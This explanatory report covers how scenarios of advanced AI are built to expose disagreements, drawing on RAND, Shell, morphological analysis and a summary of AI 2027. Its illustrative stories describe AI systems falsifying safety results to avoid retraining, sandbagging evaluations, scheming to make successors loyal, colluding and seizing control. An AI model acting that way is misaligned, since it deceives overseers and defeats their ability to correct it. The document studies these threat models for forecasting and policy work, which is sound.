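# Writing success and failure scenarios for advanced AI to find out where people disagree

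## What success and failure scenarios are and why people write them

In the debate over advanced AI, a scenario is a concrete account of how events could unfold from now to some outcome. In a failure scenario, advanced AI leads to catastrophe or to humans losing control. In a success scenario, people develop advanced AI and avoid catastrophe, and the author has to explain why they succeed. Forecasters, policy researchers and AI safety groups write these scenarios for several reasons, including to find out exactly what people disagree about.

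If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 40%, the numbers show little about why they disagree. The first person might consider a single necessary step almost impossible, or might give two necessary steps a one-in-ten chance each. Discussion does not reliably help. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a long tournament on threats to human survival, in which subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) had incentives to persuade one another. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI strategy, the two groups still disagreed about AI after months of debate, and the organisers called this their most puzzling scientific question.

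Now give the two people a story with dates. This one is invented, and far shorter than a real one:

1. In March 2028 an AI company hands most of the work of designing its next model to the models it already has.
2. By the end of that year it makes as much progress in a month as it used to make in a year, and its models are pulling far ahead of its best researchers.
3. In February 2029 its testers discover that the newest model falsifies safety results when an honest result would get it retrained.
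4. A rival is three months behind, so the company trains away the lies it can detect and keeps the model running.
5. By 2030 copies of the model run the company's data centres and much of the army's logistics, and they still pursue aims that nobody gave them.
6. In 2031 the copies lock their operators out, and nobody can get back in.

The 1% reader accepts the first three sentences but doubts the fourth. She thinks customers and the government would force a company that caught its model lying to take it out of service. The 40% reader finds the fourth sentence the least surprising in the story. The two percentages alone don't show that these readers agree about the technology but disagree about how a company behaves when a competitor is close behind.

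They may still not have found a crux, which is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Whether companies keep such models running is a crux for the first reader if good evidence that they do would raise her estimate well above 1%. It isn't a crux if she would just object to the sixth sentence instead, because the fourth was then only the first place she happened to object.

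The same story illustrates several of the field's terms. Sentence 1 describes automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of improving AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It can be slow or, as in sentence 2, fast. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The model in sentence 3 is misaligned because it pursues other goals. A success story could start with the same three sentences, then have the company withdraw the model in the fourth. That decision is a branch point, a moment from which an author writes two or more continuations. The success story then has to explain why the rival does not take the lead with an equally misaligned model.

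A forecast is a probability or date attached to a stated event, for example a 30% chance that AI systems will do most of one company's research by March 2028. Readers can extract forecasts from a story, but they are awkward to state in the prose, so sentence 4 sounds just as certain as sentence 1. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists this among the format's drawbacks, because readers cannot tell which parts the writers are confident of or which details the ending depends on, and may end up arguing about trivia.

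### From war games to oil prices to AI

The word "scenario" came into defence work from film and radio. In *Political-Military Scenarios*, DeWeerd (1967) recalled that a general asked in 1944 for the "scenario" of a recent military event, and that he thought the general was joking. DeWeerd worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did studies for the US Air Force. In the early years of American nuclear superiority, he wrote, a war game could open with a sentence or two saying that the Soviet Union attacks at a given time. Once the Soviet Union could do serious damage in return, planners had to think about limited wars, and the opening had to explain who was allied with whom and on what terms each side might stop. He also recalled a game with no opening scenario, in which the player for Britain, under threat from the Soviet Union, moved the British army to Colorado.

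Herman Kahn, who wrote scenarios of accidental nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s and later founded the Hudson Institute, explained why scenarios are useful. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, argued that a scenario forces the analyst to deal with details that abstract discussion lets one avoid. People study none of these details because no particular set looks more worth studying than the others, but they would learn a good deal from working through even a few arbitrary cases. Kahn denied that scenarios were predictions. When critics called them unrealistic, he replied that even an unrealistic scenario can help a discussion, if only by letting people point out what is unrealistic about it. Using stories to locate disagreement largely extends that idea. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes a precursor to success and failure stories, in which one starts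 from a future that one wants to reach or avoid and asks what sequence of events might lead there.

The oil company Shell turned the technique into a business practice. Its planning system of the late 1960s projected six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work and tried the technique. Wack (1985) reports in *Scenarios* that his team first combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four futures that managers could not act on. A more polished set, built in 1971 for the whole Shell group, had the same problem.

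The September 1972 version got further. In one family of scenarios, the oil-producing countries held back supply and prices jumped around 1975. In the other, supply stayed sufficient, as most Shell managers took for granted, and the team spelled out what that would require. They called one of these the "three miracles" scenario. First, explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once. Shell's own exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance, so if the finds were independent, the joint chance for just four provinces would be below 1%. Second, the producing countries would have to deplete their one great asset to meet their customers' demand, and keep the proceeds in bank deposits that lost value. Third, because there would be no spare capacity, there could be no war in the region, serious accident or unexpected peak in demand. In effect, Wack's team had written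 a success story to show the managers who believed in it which events they were counting on. Wack credits it with making top management realize how disruptive the coming change would be.

The oil embargo came in the autumn of 1973. Shell's planners had anticipated the direction of events but were about two years off on the date, and fewer people had listened to them than the legend implies. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentations. The story also comes mostly from insiders. More generally, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, describe mixed evidence on whether scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision.

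In *Living in the Futures*, a history of scenario planning, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, report that Shell generally avoided preferring one scenario to another. They consider it a trap to write a "good" future and a "bad" one, because there is nothing to learn in heaven and nobody wants to visit hell. They also thought it a strength of stories that managers did not have to be for or against them. In the AI debate, by contrast, people have already taken positions on how it ends but lack an account of how we would get there. The warning still applies to how these scenarios are written, because a story that is all disaster or all triumph from its first page gives a reader no particular sentence to reject.

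AI Impacts, a small think tank that studies the future of AI, applied the method to AI in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). Participants wrote short future histories and revised them through rounds of criticism. AI Impacts wanted to check that abstract views, especially hypothesised extinction scenarios and proposed safe ones, have plausible concrete instances. It also hoped to sharpen people's intuitions, notice themes that recur across stories, reduce bias in thinking about the future by covering more possibilities, and keep a collection for others to use.

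Writing an internally consistent scenario can be difficult. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for one of the project's workshops. In it he quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris saying that he could not write even one internally consistent trajectory for anything but a ridiculously fast takeoff. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and so on. He says that this made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future", and he sometimes kept an implausible event because he could think of nothing better. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, he recalls that people at the workshop understood the task differently, with some writing dated timelines and others writing a day in the life of a character with an AI husband. The timelines are better for finding disagreements, because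 readers can dispute specific dates and causes more easily than the mood of a story.

### Four uses of a scenario

People write scenarios to predict, to prepare for several futures, to test a plan, or to find out where they disagree. Arguments about scenarios often go wrong because a critic judges a scenario written for one purpose by the standard of another.

*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a prediction in that it describes their best guess, but they did not expect it to come true exactly as written. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of that exact story is extremely small, since every added claim makes the whole less likely, but that he expected broad similarities with what happens. Such a scenario succeeds if events broadly resemble it and it is more accurate than what other people wrote at the time. In 2021, Kokotajlo asked anyone who held his errors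 against him to produce their own story from that year that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a fair standard among forecasters, but it will not satisfy a critic who thinks nobody should have offered so detailed a guess.

Scenario planning means preparing for several different futures without betting on one. Shell used it for oil, and CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* applies it to AI, with five scenarios that range from a new "AI winter" (a long slump in the field) to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test a policy against each. None of the five has to be likely. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, each scenario should be plausible, consistent, relevant to the decision at hand and a challenge to what the organisation expects, and the scenarios should differ from each other by more than small changes to one base case.

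Planners hope that scenarios will help them recognise early which future they are in. An indicator is an observable event or measurement that would favour one scenario over another. *Scenario planning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts the exercise as useful if people who see the indicators can tell which scenario they are in and act quickly. It is also useful if all the scenarios share some feature, because a plan can then rely on that feature. Convergence Analysis points out that a given strategy will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone still has to forecast which scenarios are more likely.

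Scenario scrutiny means testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it works. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, recommends the practice for AI policy. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether any company or government in the story is passing up a move that would obviously serve it. While drafting one scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI systems could outdo human programmers. It then noticed that a robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance, many of which did not exist. So it added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story, and changed its view of what governments should fund now.

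This work produced AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented it in July 2026 as a proposal to slow AI development, and AI Futures Project likewise calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Scrutiny of such a plan succeeds when it exposes a weak point that the author can repair, or persuades the author to drop the plan. Producing a plausible story is less of an achievement than it looks. AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should demand but which does not settle who gets the contract. People can also cheat, and DeWeerd complained in 1967 about scenarios written expressly to make a weapons system look good.

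Scenarios have to meet different requirements when the aim is to locate a disagreement, as the same group's discussion of legal liability shows. In a story where two companies race and the leader's AI is misaligned, a law that makes developers pay for harm changes little about what the leader does next. A defender of the law may answer that the danger is instead people misusing AI, and that in that future the courts survive long enough to make companies pay. The defender and a critic of the law then disagree about liability because they disagree about which future they are in.

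Ideally, two people find a specific event about which they have different expectations, and both agree that they would shift their views if their own expectation proved wrong. Neither has to change their mind on the spot. The story need not be probable either. Both readers of the invented story above could give the full sequence less than one chance in a hundred, the 40% reader because catastrophe could happen in so many other ways, and still learn where they disagree. It is a poor result if one of them can say only that the whole story is far-fetched. If they search honestly and find no event in the next few years on which they differ, they learn the less welcome fact that events in those years will probably not settle their argument.

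One text can serve more than one of these purposes, and an objection may apply to only one of them. *AI 2040* maintains that its plan is plausible enough to aim for, not that Washington and Beijing will follow it, so the objection that they could never behave that way counts against it, while the objection that they won't does not show a false prediction. *AI 2027* began as a prediction, but it also invited readers to debate and counter it and offered $100 for any error. A reader who takes up that invitation is using it to locate a disagreement.

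For that last use, writing a story is only an early part of the work. Someone first has to choose which futures to write about, then write at least one story that ends badly and one that ends well. Critics test the drafts by marking what they find implausible or by role-playing the companies and governments in them. The writers then estimate how probable the stories are, because a detailed story is easy to imagine and so tends to seem more likely than it is. They compare the stories to find the steps people disagree about, put those steps to experts as questions, and bring the opposing camps together to discuss the answers. Once the dates in the stories have passed, someone has to check the stories against what happened.

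## Choosing which futures to write about

A writer can put all the work into one detailed path or spread it over several contrasting ones. Convergence Analysis' *AI Clarity*, a 2024 research agenda, uses the word "scenario" more broadly, both for a year-by-year account of one path and for a whole class of futures, such as all those in which AI transforms society through a collection of separate services. Only the detailed kind is much use for finding disagreements, because it lets readers point to the sentence where they stop believing the account.

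A single path supplies more such sentences for the same effort, but it is less informative when a reader rejects an early event. A reader who doesn't believe that AI systems will take over AI research in 2028 may expect it in 2035 or never, and those are very different views. The story shows where the reader stops believing it but not what they expect instead. A second story, in which progress stalls, would help tell the two views apart.

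Several stories bring a different problem. Readers may pick the one they like and defend it whole, which is little better than trading percentages. A good compromise is a set of stories that share an opening and split at a stated event, so that two readers can look for the last page on which they agree. (*AI 2040* also discusses alternatives to the plan it recommends.)

### Three ways to build a set

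The quickest method is to take the two factors that planners consider most uncertain, pick two extremes of each, and combine them into four futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers two such axes: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant developer controls it or several compete. Four stories are few enough to remember, but every other factor then stays fixed or varies without a plan. For example, these axes leave out alignment, which is almost the only thing many people disagree about.

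Morphological analysis can handle more factors. The analyst lists the parameters that matter and the values each can take, forms every combination, and removes those whose values are incompatible. The number of combinations grows fast as parameters are added, so removing the incompatible ones takes most of the work.

Writers can also start from an outcome and work backwards. Convergence Analysis calls the pathways to catastrophe "threat models" and the pathways to avoiding it "theories of victory". The catastrophes should differ in their causes. One common list of causes is deliberate misuse, races between developers or states, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. If a writer starts only from the last of these, a reader who mainly fears engineered pandemics will find every failure story irrelevant.

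Fewer people have worked on theories of victory than on failure scenarios, and it is easy to end one too early. If the world reaches a state where the risk of catastrophe stays at only 1% a year, the risk over a century is about 63%.

### A worked example

The last two methods combine well. Morphological analysis can supply the settings, and each setting can then have a good and a bad ending. Take four parameters for AI takeoff, with three values each:

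- **AI's share of AI research:** some, most, or all of it.
- **Length of takeoff:** a decade or more, a few years, or some months.
- **Final lead of the top developer:** a few months, a year or two, or out of reach.
- **Governments:** leave it to companies, race each other, or agree on limits.

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Five rules reduce them:

1. The more of the research AI systems do, the shorter the takeoff. "Some" goes only with a decade, "most" with a few years, "all" with months. This leaves 27.
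2. Over a decade rivals copy the leader, so the lead stays at a few months. If takeoff lasts only months, the leader gets out of reach. If it lasts a few years, the lead can be a few months or a year or two. This leaves 12.
3. Governments race only when a rival is close, so racing requires a lead of a few months. This leaves 10.
4. Governments neither race nor negotiate over a change that takes a decade. This leaves 8.
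5. Governments cannot negotiate limits within some months. This leaves 7.

| AI's share of research | Takeoff | Final lead | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | A decade or more | A few months | Leave it to companies |
| Most | A few years | A few months | Leave it to companies |
| Most | A few years | A few months | Race |
| Most | A few years | A few months | Agree on limits |
| Most | A few years | A year or two | Leave it to companies |
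| Most | A few years | A year or two | Agree on limits |
| All | Some months | Out of reach | Leave it to companies |

A writer who thinks the size of the lead matters little could merge two pairs of rows and write five stories.

Most of these rules are opinions about the world rather than matters of logic. Someone who expects a shortage of chips to slow even fully automated research will reject the first rule and allow "all" to go with "a few years", which restores five combinations, for a total of twelve. Rejecting a rule also reveals a disagreement before anyone has written a story, so it is worth publishing the rules and asking people which ones they would reject.

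### How many parameters a person can handle

Corin Katzke reviewed these methods in 2024 for Convergence Analysis, on the grounds that neither AI experts nor forecasters had predicted AI reliably. The simplest sets of scenarios vary one parameter. The economist Anton Korinek varied the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks: about five years away, about twenty, or no AGI and business as usual. The AI company Anthropic used three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Katzke combines the two sets into nine scenarios and points out that people's preferences can depend on the combination. A person might prefer that AGI come later and that making AI safe be easy, but still want AGI soon if making it safe turns out to be easy. So two people who agree about each parameter separately can disagree about a combination.

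Katzke estimates that people can reason through such a set by hand if it has no more than about four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether EU competition law would stay enforceable as AI develops, had 486 combinations. They assessed the law against one parameter at a time, so they could not see most of the effects of parameters combining. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters with 47 values in total, which allow 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts on each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that best matched the clusters in the answers.

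Katzke objects that those four scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do. This matters less to someone looking for disagreement, because a cluster of expert opinion is roughly a camp. But the clusters show only which views go together, so the writer still has to work out why they do.

Clarke and colleagues drew a diagram of how 26 parameters influence one another and the chance of catastrophe. Katzke finds the diagram fragile because so much of it has to be right for it to be useful. He recommends starting with a narrow scope, such as scenarios in which transformative AI arrives soon. Clarke and Martin sort stories of AI takeover by far fewer than 26 variables.

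### Five futures from nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis to build its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. They dropped public backlash because it acts mainly through other parameters, such as the chance of a treaty, and job losses because these largely follow from what AI systems can do.

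Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question. Three ask whether AI agents can reliably do common office tasks, whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and whether anyone knows how to align systems whose work humans can no longer check. Two more ask whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse and whether very large models are free to download. Another two ask whether one developer is a year ahead of all others and whether the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The last two ask whether the American and Chinese governments are racing each other through huge national projects, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed binding limits.

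Nine such questions allow 512 combinations. The staff struck out pairs and triples of answers that they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Some of the exclusions are debatable. They ruled out an arms race without automated AI research. They also ruled out scenarios without a treaty in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone else but the United States is less than a year ahead of China. Read literally, this rule excludes a Chinese developer with a year's lead, so it seems to assume that any developer that far ahead is American.

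They also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models lead to no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and they wanted a manageable number of stories. That is reasonable if the readers are policymakers. But someone who disagrees with critics of such models, and thinks the models are mostly harmless, has no story to choose.

Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government, including Kokotajlo, commented on the drafts in writing and in group discussions. The organisers excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep the group independent of commercial interests, which also excluded many of the people who build the systems. The first draft assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense standoff was more likely, so the final version has an ending for each. The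 staff decided not to give the scenarios probabilities because they wanted readers to think about each path and the decisions along it.

The published set has five scenarios with two endings each:

| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls for lack of good data and investment | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate with useful but supervised agents | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
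| Diplomacy | Alarming incidents push states to cooperate | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms race | The US and China treat AI as a military asset | Hot war; Multipolar world |
| Take-off | AI systems automate their own development | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

Plateau describes a slowdown by late 2026 that did not happen, but its branch point is still a good model for writers. In 2027 an invented company, FrontierAI, bets on a training run five times larger than any before. In one ending the result disappoints and investment collapses, and in the other the run works and rivals soon copy it. The Diplomacy endings also split on something readers can have a view about. In one, researchers learn to detect deception inside a model. In the other, models stop reasoning in readable text, and researchers lose what insight they had.

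Humans lose control to AI in only one of the ten endings, so the set is more useful for arguing about geopolitics or corporate power than about misalignment.

### Letting a program choose the set

Workshops usually produce three to five stories from the few factors participants have time to discuss, and these stories tend to describe familiar futures. Abdelwahed and colleagues therefore use a program, Polyscene, to choose the futures. It adapts automated planning, a branch of AI that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Polyscene looks for all the different futures it can reach within a maximum number of events, rather than for a way to reach a set goal.

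An analyst first describes the starting state, the possible events with their preconditions and effects, and what each actor wants. The analyst also names the "drivers", the variables whose final values distinguish one future from another. The program then keeps a sequence of events only if it passes four tests:

- It never reaches a state that the analyst has declared contradictory.
- Its events are causally connected, and each actor's moves serve that actor's aims, answer somebody else's move, or prepare for a move that does one of these.
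- Something the organisation cares about ends up different.
- The drivers do not all end as the organisation expects.

Polyscene returns one passing sequence for each distinct combination of final driver values. It does not rank sequences by probability, so it does not favor familiar futures over strange ones.

To test Polyscene, the researchers set its clock to 1 January 2021 and compared its stories with what happened over the next five years. One test covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, with 65 types of event and a limit of five events per story. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war. Across the eight outcomes Polyscene returned, five pairs fought at least once. Three of those pairs did go to war by January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran and Ukraine and Russia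 and the United States, did not. Nor did any of the ten pairs that never fought in Polyscene's outcomes.

The program's starting state, which a script compiled mostly from news data, already marked seven of the 15 pairs as hostile or tense, and all five of the program's warring pairs were among those seven. Five pairs drawn at random from the seven would include all three real wars about 29% of the time. Drawing from all 15 would do so about 2% of the time, but using that as the baseline overstates how well the program did. The researchers also chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and they don't present the exercise as a standalone test.

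A story can reach the right outcome by an odd route. In the story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support, but in the real war Iran supplied drones to Russia.

A second test covered shipping disruptions at the Suez and Panama canals, the Strait of Hormuz and Baltimore's port. Polyscene found the diversion of ships from the Red Sea and the closure of Baltimore's port. It missed the stoppages at European car plants that ran short of parts in January 2024, because that chain needed more than five events. For Panama, it had diverted ships going around South America, but the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across the country by rail, which the researchers had not included among the possible events. A bigger event budget helps with the first kind of miss, but not when the analyst has left an event out. In the war test, budgets of four, five, six and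 seven events gave 5, 8, 9 and 11 outcomes.

The researchers found it much easier to describe wars than supply chains, because political scientists already had a standard list of event types. Anyone who applied Polyscene to AI would probably have to draw up such a list first. Polyscene also treats two stories with the same ending as duplicates, which doesn't suit a search for disagreement, because two people may both expect a catastrophe but differ completely on how it comes about. To keep both stories, the analyst would have to make some of the earlier events drivers too.

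### Whether scenarios cure tunnel vision

Planners often recommend scenarios as a remedy for tunnel vision (attending only to familiar futures) and anchoring (staying too close to the first assumption one meets). There is less evidence for this than half a century of use would suggest. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, observe that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely tests this robustly. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* similarly argues that success stories are weak evidence because they don't show the technique's limits. Wack's account of Shell is one such story.

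Some of the best field evidence comes from American freight transport. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran three workshops in which experts judged proposed investments in roads, ports and railways. In two of the workshops, the experts gave their views before seeing any scenario, after working through one, and after hearing about all of them.

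A single scenario moved experts' opinions toward the investments that suited it. In the second workshop, 63% of the changed judgments about those investments became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. After the experts had heard about every scenario, about 70% of their judgments differed from their initial ones, but their average confidence had barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. Of two earlier experiments with students, one had found that confidence fell and the other that it rose. In the third workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way to invest fell from 65% to 50%. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effects.

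Laboratory results are mixed too. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found in an experiment with 252 management students that scenario planning made them less susceptible to how a choice is worded. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had people play a business game that required a change of strategy to succeed. Players who imagined several futures were more likely to switch, but the effect was smaller if their old strategy had worked very well. But *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports that real but slanted background material dramatically changed the scenarios that managers and students went on to write. Apparently, an exercise can weaken people's old assumptions and also lead them to adopt the organiser's assumptions.

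None of these experiments was about AI or designed to find where people disagree, but they suggest that it helps to ask readers what they expect before they see any story, and to vary which story different readers see first. Stories may not change the minds of the most certain people. In the first freight workshop, one scenario changed 36% of the judgments that experts had held with the highest confidence, and about 70% of the rest.

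### Signs of a badly chosen set

The most common fault is probably an unstated assumption that all the stories share. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* gives the example of executives who treat rail tracks as fixed while they study changes in customers' habits. In AI scenarios, the assumption might be that chips stay scarce or that the leading developer is American. The writers will have trouble noticing the assumption because they share it, but they can list everything that is true in all their stories and show the list to someone from the opposing camp. Another warning sign is a reader who says that none of the stories is close to what he expects and can't find a point where his own version would branch off.

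Stories that lie along one scale, such as Anthropic's optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases, have a different fault. Readers will tend to take the middle one as the forecast, even if no probabilities are given, and people who disagree sharply can all settle on it without discovering their disagreement. Readers could make the same mistake with the worked example above. Takeoff lasts a few years in five of its seven rows only because the rules exclude fewer combinations at that length, so the count isn't a forecast of how long takeoff will last.

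A set of scenarios can also vary several assumptions together. If takeoff is slow, alignment easy and governments cooperative in one story, and all three are reversed in the other, a reader's preference for the first doesn't show which of the three he is relying on. The writer would learn more by adding a third story that changes only one of them than by lengthening either of the first two. If people from opposing camps pick the same story as closest to what they expect, they may agree about the period it covers, or the writer may have left out the event that divides them. The writer can easily find out by asking each of them to continue the story by a few years.

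## Writing a failure story

A writer who chose a future by working backwards from a catastrophe should still write the story forwards. Kokotajlo complains in *What 2026 looks like* that most authors decide on an ending and then arrange events to reach it. Such a story is poor for finding disagreements. If a president ignores a warning only because the plot requires it, a reader who objects has found a flaw in the plot and may agree with the writer about everything else.

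With some additions from later practice, Kokotajlo's year-by-year method runs as follows:

1. Describe the present, with figures: who has which AI systems, how many chips, how much money.
2. Choose a period. A year will do while little happens, but a month may be too long once AI systems do most of the research.
3. List the actors, and write down what each one wants and what it knows.
4. Write what each actor does in the period and what follows from all those moves together, with dates and numbers.
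5. Treat the result as settled fact, bring the list of actors up to date, and write the next period.
6. When you reach an ending, put the draft aside and start again from the present.

The fifth step, conditioning, makes later events depend on earlier ones in ways a reader can trace. In Kokotajlo's story, chatbots are fun but unreliable in 2022, investors fund many applications in 2023 that mostly don't work yet, and the excitement fades in 2024. In 2025 researchers build a language model into a larger system that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts. Assistants finally become useful in 2026 by using the same technique, so a reader who rejects the 2025 breakthrough has to reject the useful assistants too, or explain them another way.

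Going year by year also raises questions a writer would otherwise miss. Kokotajlo recalls in *forecasts vs. fiction* that once everybody in his scenario was talking to chatbots, he had to consider how the chatbots would answer questions about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull answers, and that customers would then demand more personality.

Readers can correct a specific claim, but not a vague one about AI "reshaping the media". Kokotajlo wrote that most of America would get its news from sites like Twitter and Reddit in 2024, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that this was probably an exaggeration, since many older Americans use television, radio and print.

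The length of the periods can distort the pace of a story. Writers may tend to put about one large event in each period, so a story written in two-year steps would unfold more slowly than one written in one-year steps. Writers can check for this by rewriting a few years with a different step length and seeing whether the dates of events change.

The 2021 story took Kokotajlo roughly two months of half-time work, and *AI 2027* took about five people more than half a year. But he has also run sessions in which people write a scenario in three hours. Beginners can skip the research by accepting most of someone else's story and writing a new branch from the point where they stop believing it. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*.

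### What each actor wants and knows

Listing the actors exposes gaps in a plot. In the invented story from the start of this report, for example, testers discover in February 2029 that the newest model falsifies safety results. The company retrains the model and keeps it running.

| Actor | Wants | Knows |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | To stay ahead of the rival | The test results, and that the rival is three months behind |
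| Testers | To withdraw the model | That it falsified results, but not whether retraining removed the cause |
| Rival company | To catch up | Nothing about the test results |
| Government | An American lead and no scandal | What the company chooses to report |
| The model | To avoid retraining that changes its aims | Which of its lies the testers caught |

The third row shows that the story depends on the results staying secret from the rival. If the rival learned of them, it would have a strong reason to publish them and demand that the government step in. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo noticed that companies a few months behind the leader gain from raising the alarm about safety, even if they showed little interest in it before.

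The table also clarifies the 1% reader's objection. Customers and the government can force the company to withdraw the model only if they find out about the results. She and the writer may actually disagree about whether such results leak.

### *AI 2027* as a model case

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the 2021 story, and Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the job limited what he could say in public. Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. They wrote up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Many times, they then scrapped the draft and started over, which was useful because a writer cannot tell which details of 2026 matter until 2028 is written. When they reached the events of 2027, they paused to play war games and borrowed ideas from them without copying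 any one game's result. More than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging.

The main actor is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AI systems that can speed up AI research. Its Chinese competitor is DeepCent. The last column of the table shows how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

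| Date | System | What changes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under close management | 1.5× |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human coders | 4× |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Leaves most human researchers with nothing useful to add | 10× |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperforms any human at AI research | 50× |

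At a 1.5× speed-up, a week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. These multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress, which makes up about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which grows at its normal rate, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress makes overall progress about five times as fast.

China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain lets its models reason in long strings of numbers instead of words, which is more efficient but impossible for people to read. The company trains its models mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and can reward honesty only where it can check the answers. Agent-4 ends up pursuing research success and its own influence, and treats the company's rules as an annoying constraint. OpenBrain has Agent-4 working on its successor, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

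OpenBrain then catches Agent-4, which does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. Tools that monitor its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover. None of this is proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee to decide what to do.

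The story branches at the committee's vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, two of the ten members vote the other way, so the committee decides 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. Meanwhile, American and Chinese AI systems each persuade their own country's military to build up against the other country. The two sides' systems then negotiate a peace under which they are both replaced by an AI that they design together and that serves them. In mid-2030 this AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

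After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. Researchers question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies tell contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a less capable model that has to reason in readable English, then develops better-aligned successors from it. Meanwhile the President makes the trailing American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which makes up for the lost time. Humans stay in control, but that control belongs to a small committee of executives and officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this branch second, and they don't recommend it as a plan.

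The vote is a decisive step, meaning the ending would be different without it, but it is not the only one. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A reader could accept everything about the committee and still reject the ending because they expect a different engineering decision seven months earlier. Writers should look for such earlier steps, because the dramatic scene attracts most of the attention.

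Notes and appendices also contain the doubts that the narrative leaves out. In the narrative, OpenBrain catches Agent-4, but according to a note, such scheming could very plausibly go unnoticed. According to another appendix, the story mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026, but progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than in the story. AI Futures Project regards April 2027 as the last point in the story that is anywhere close to a robust prediction.

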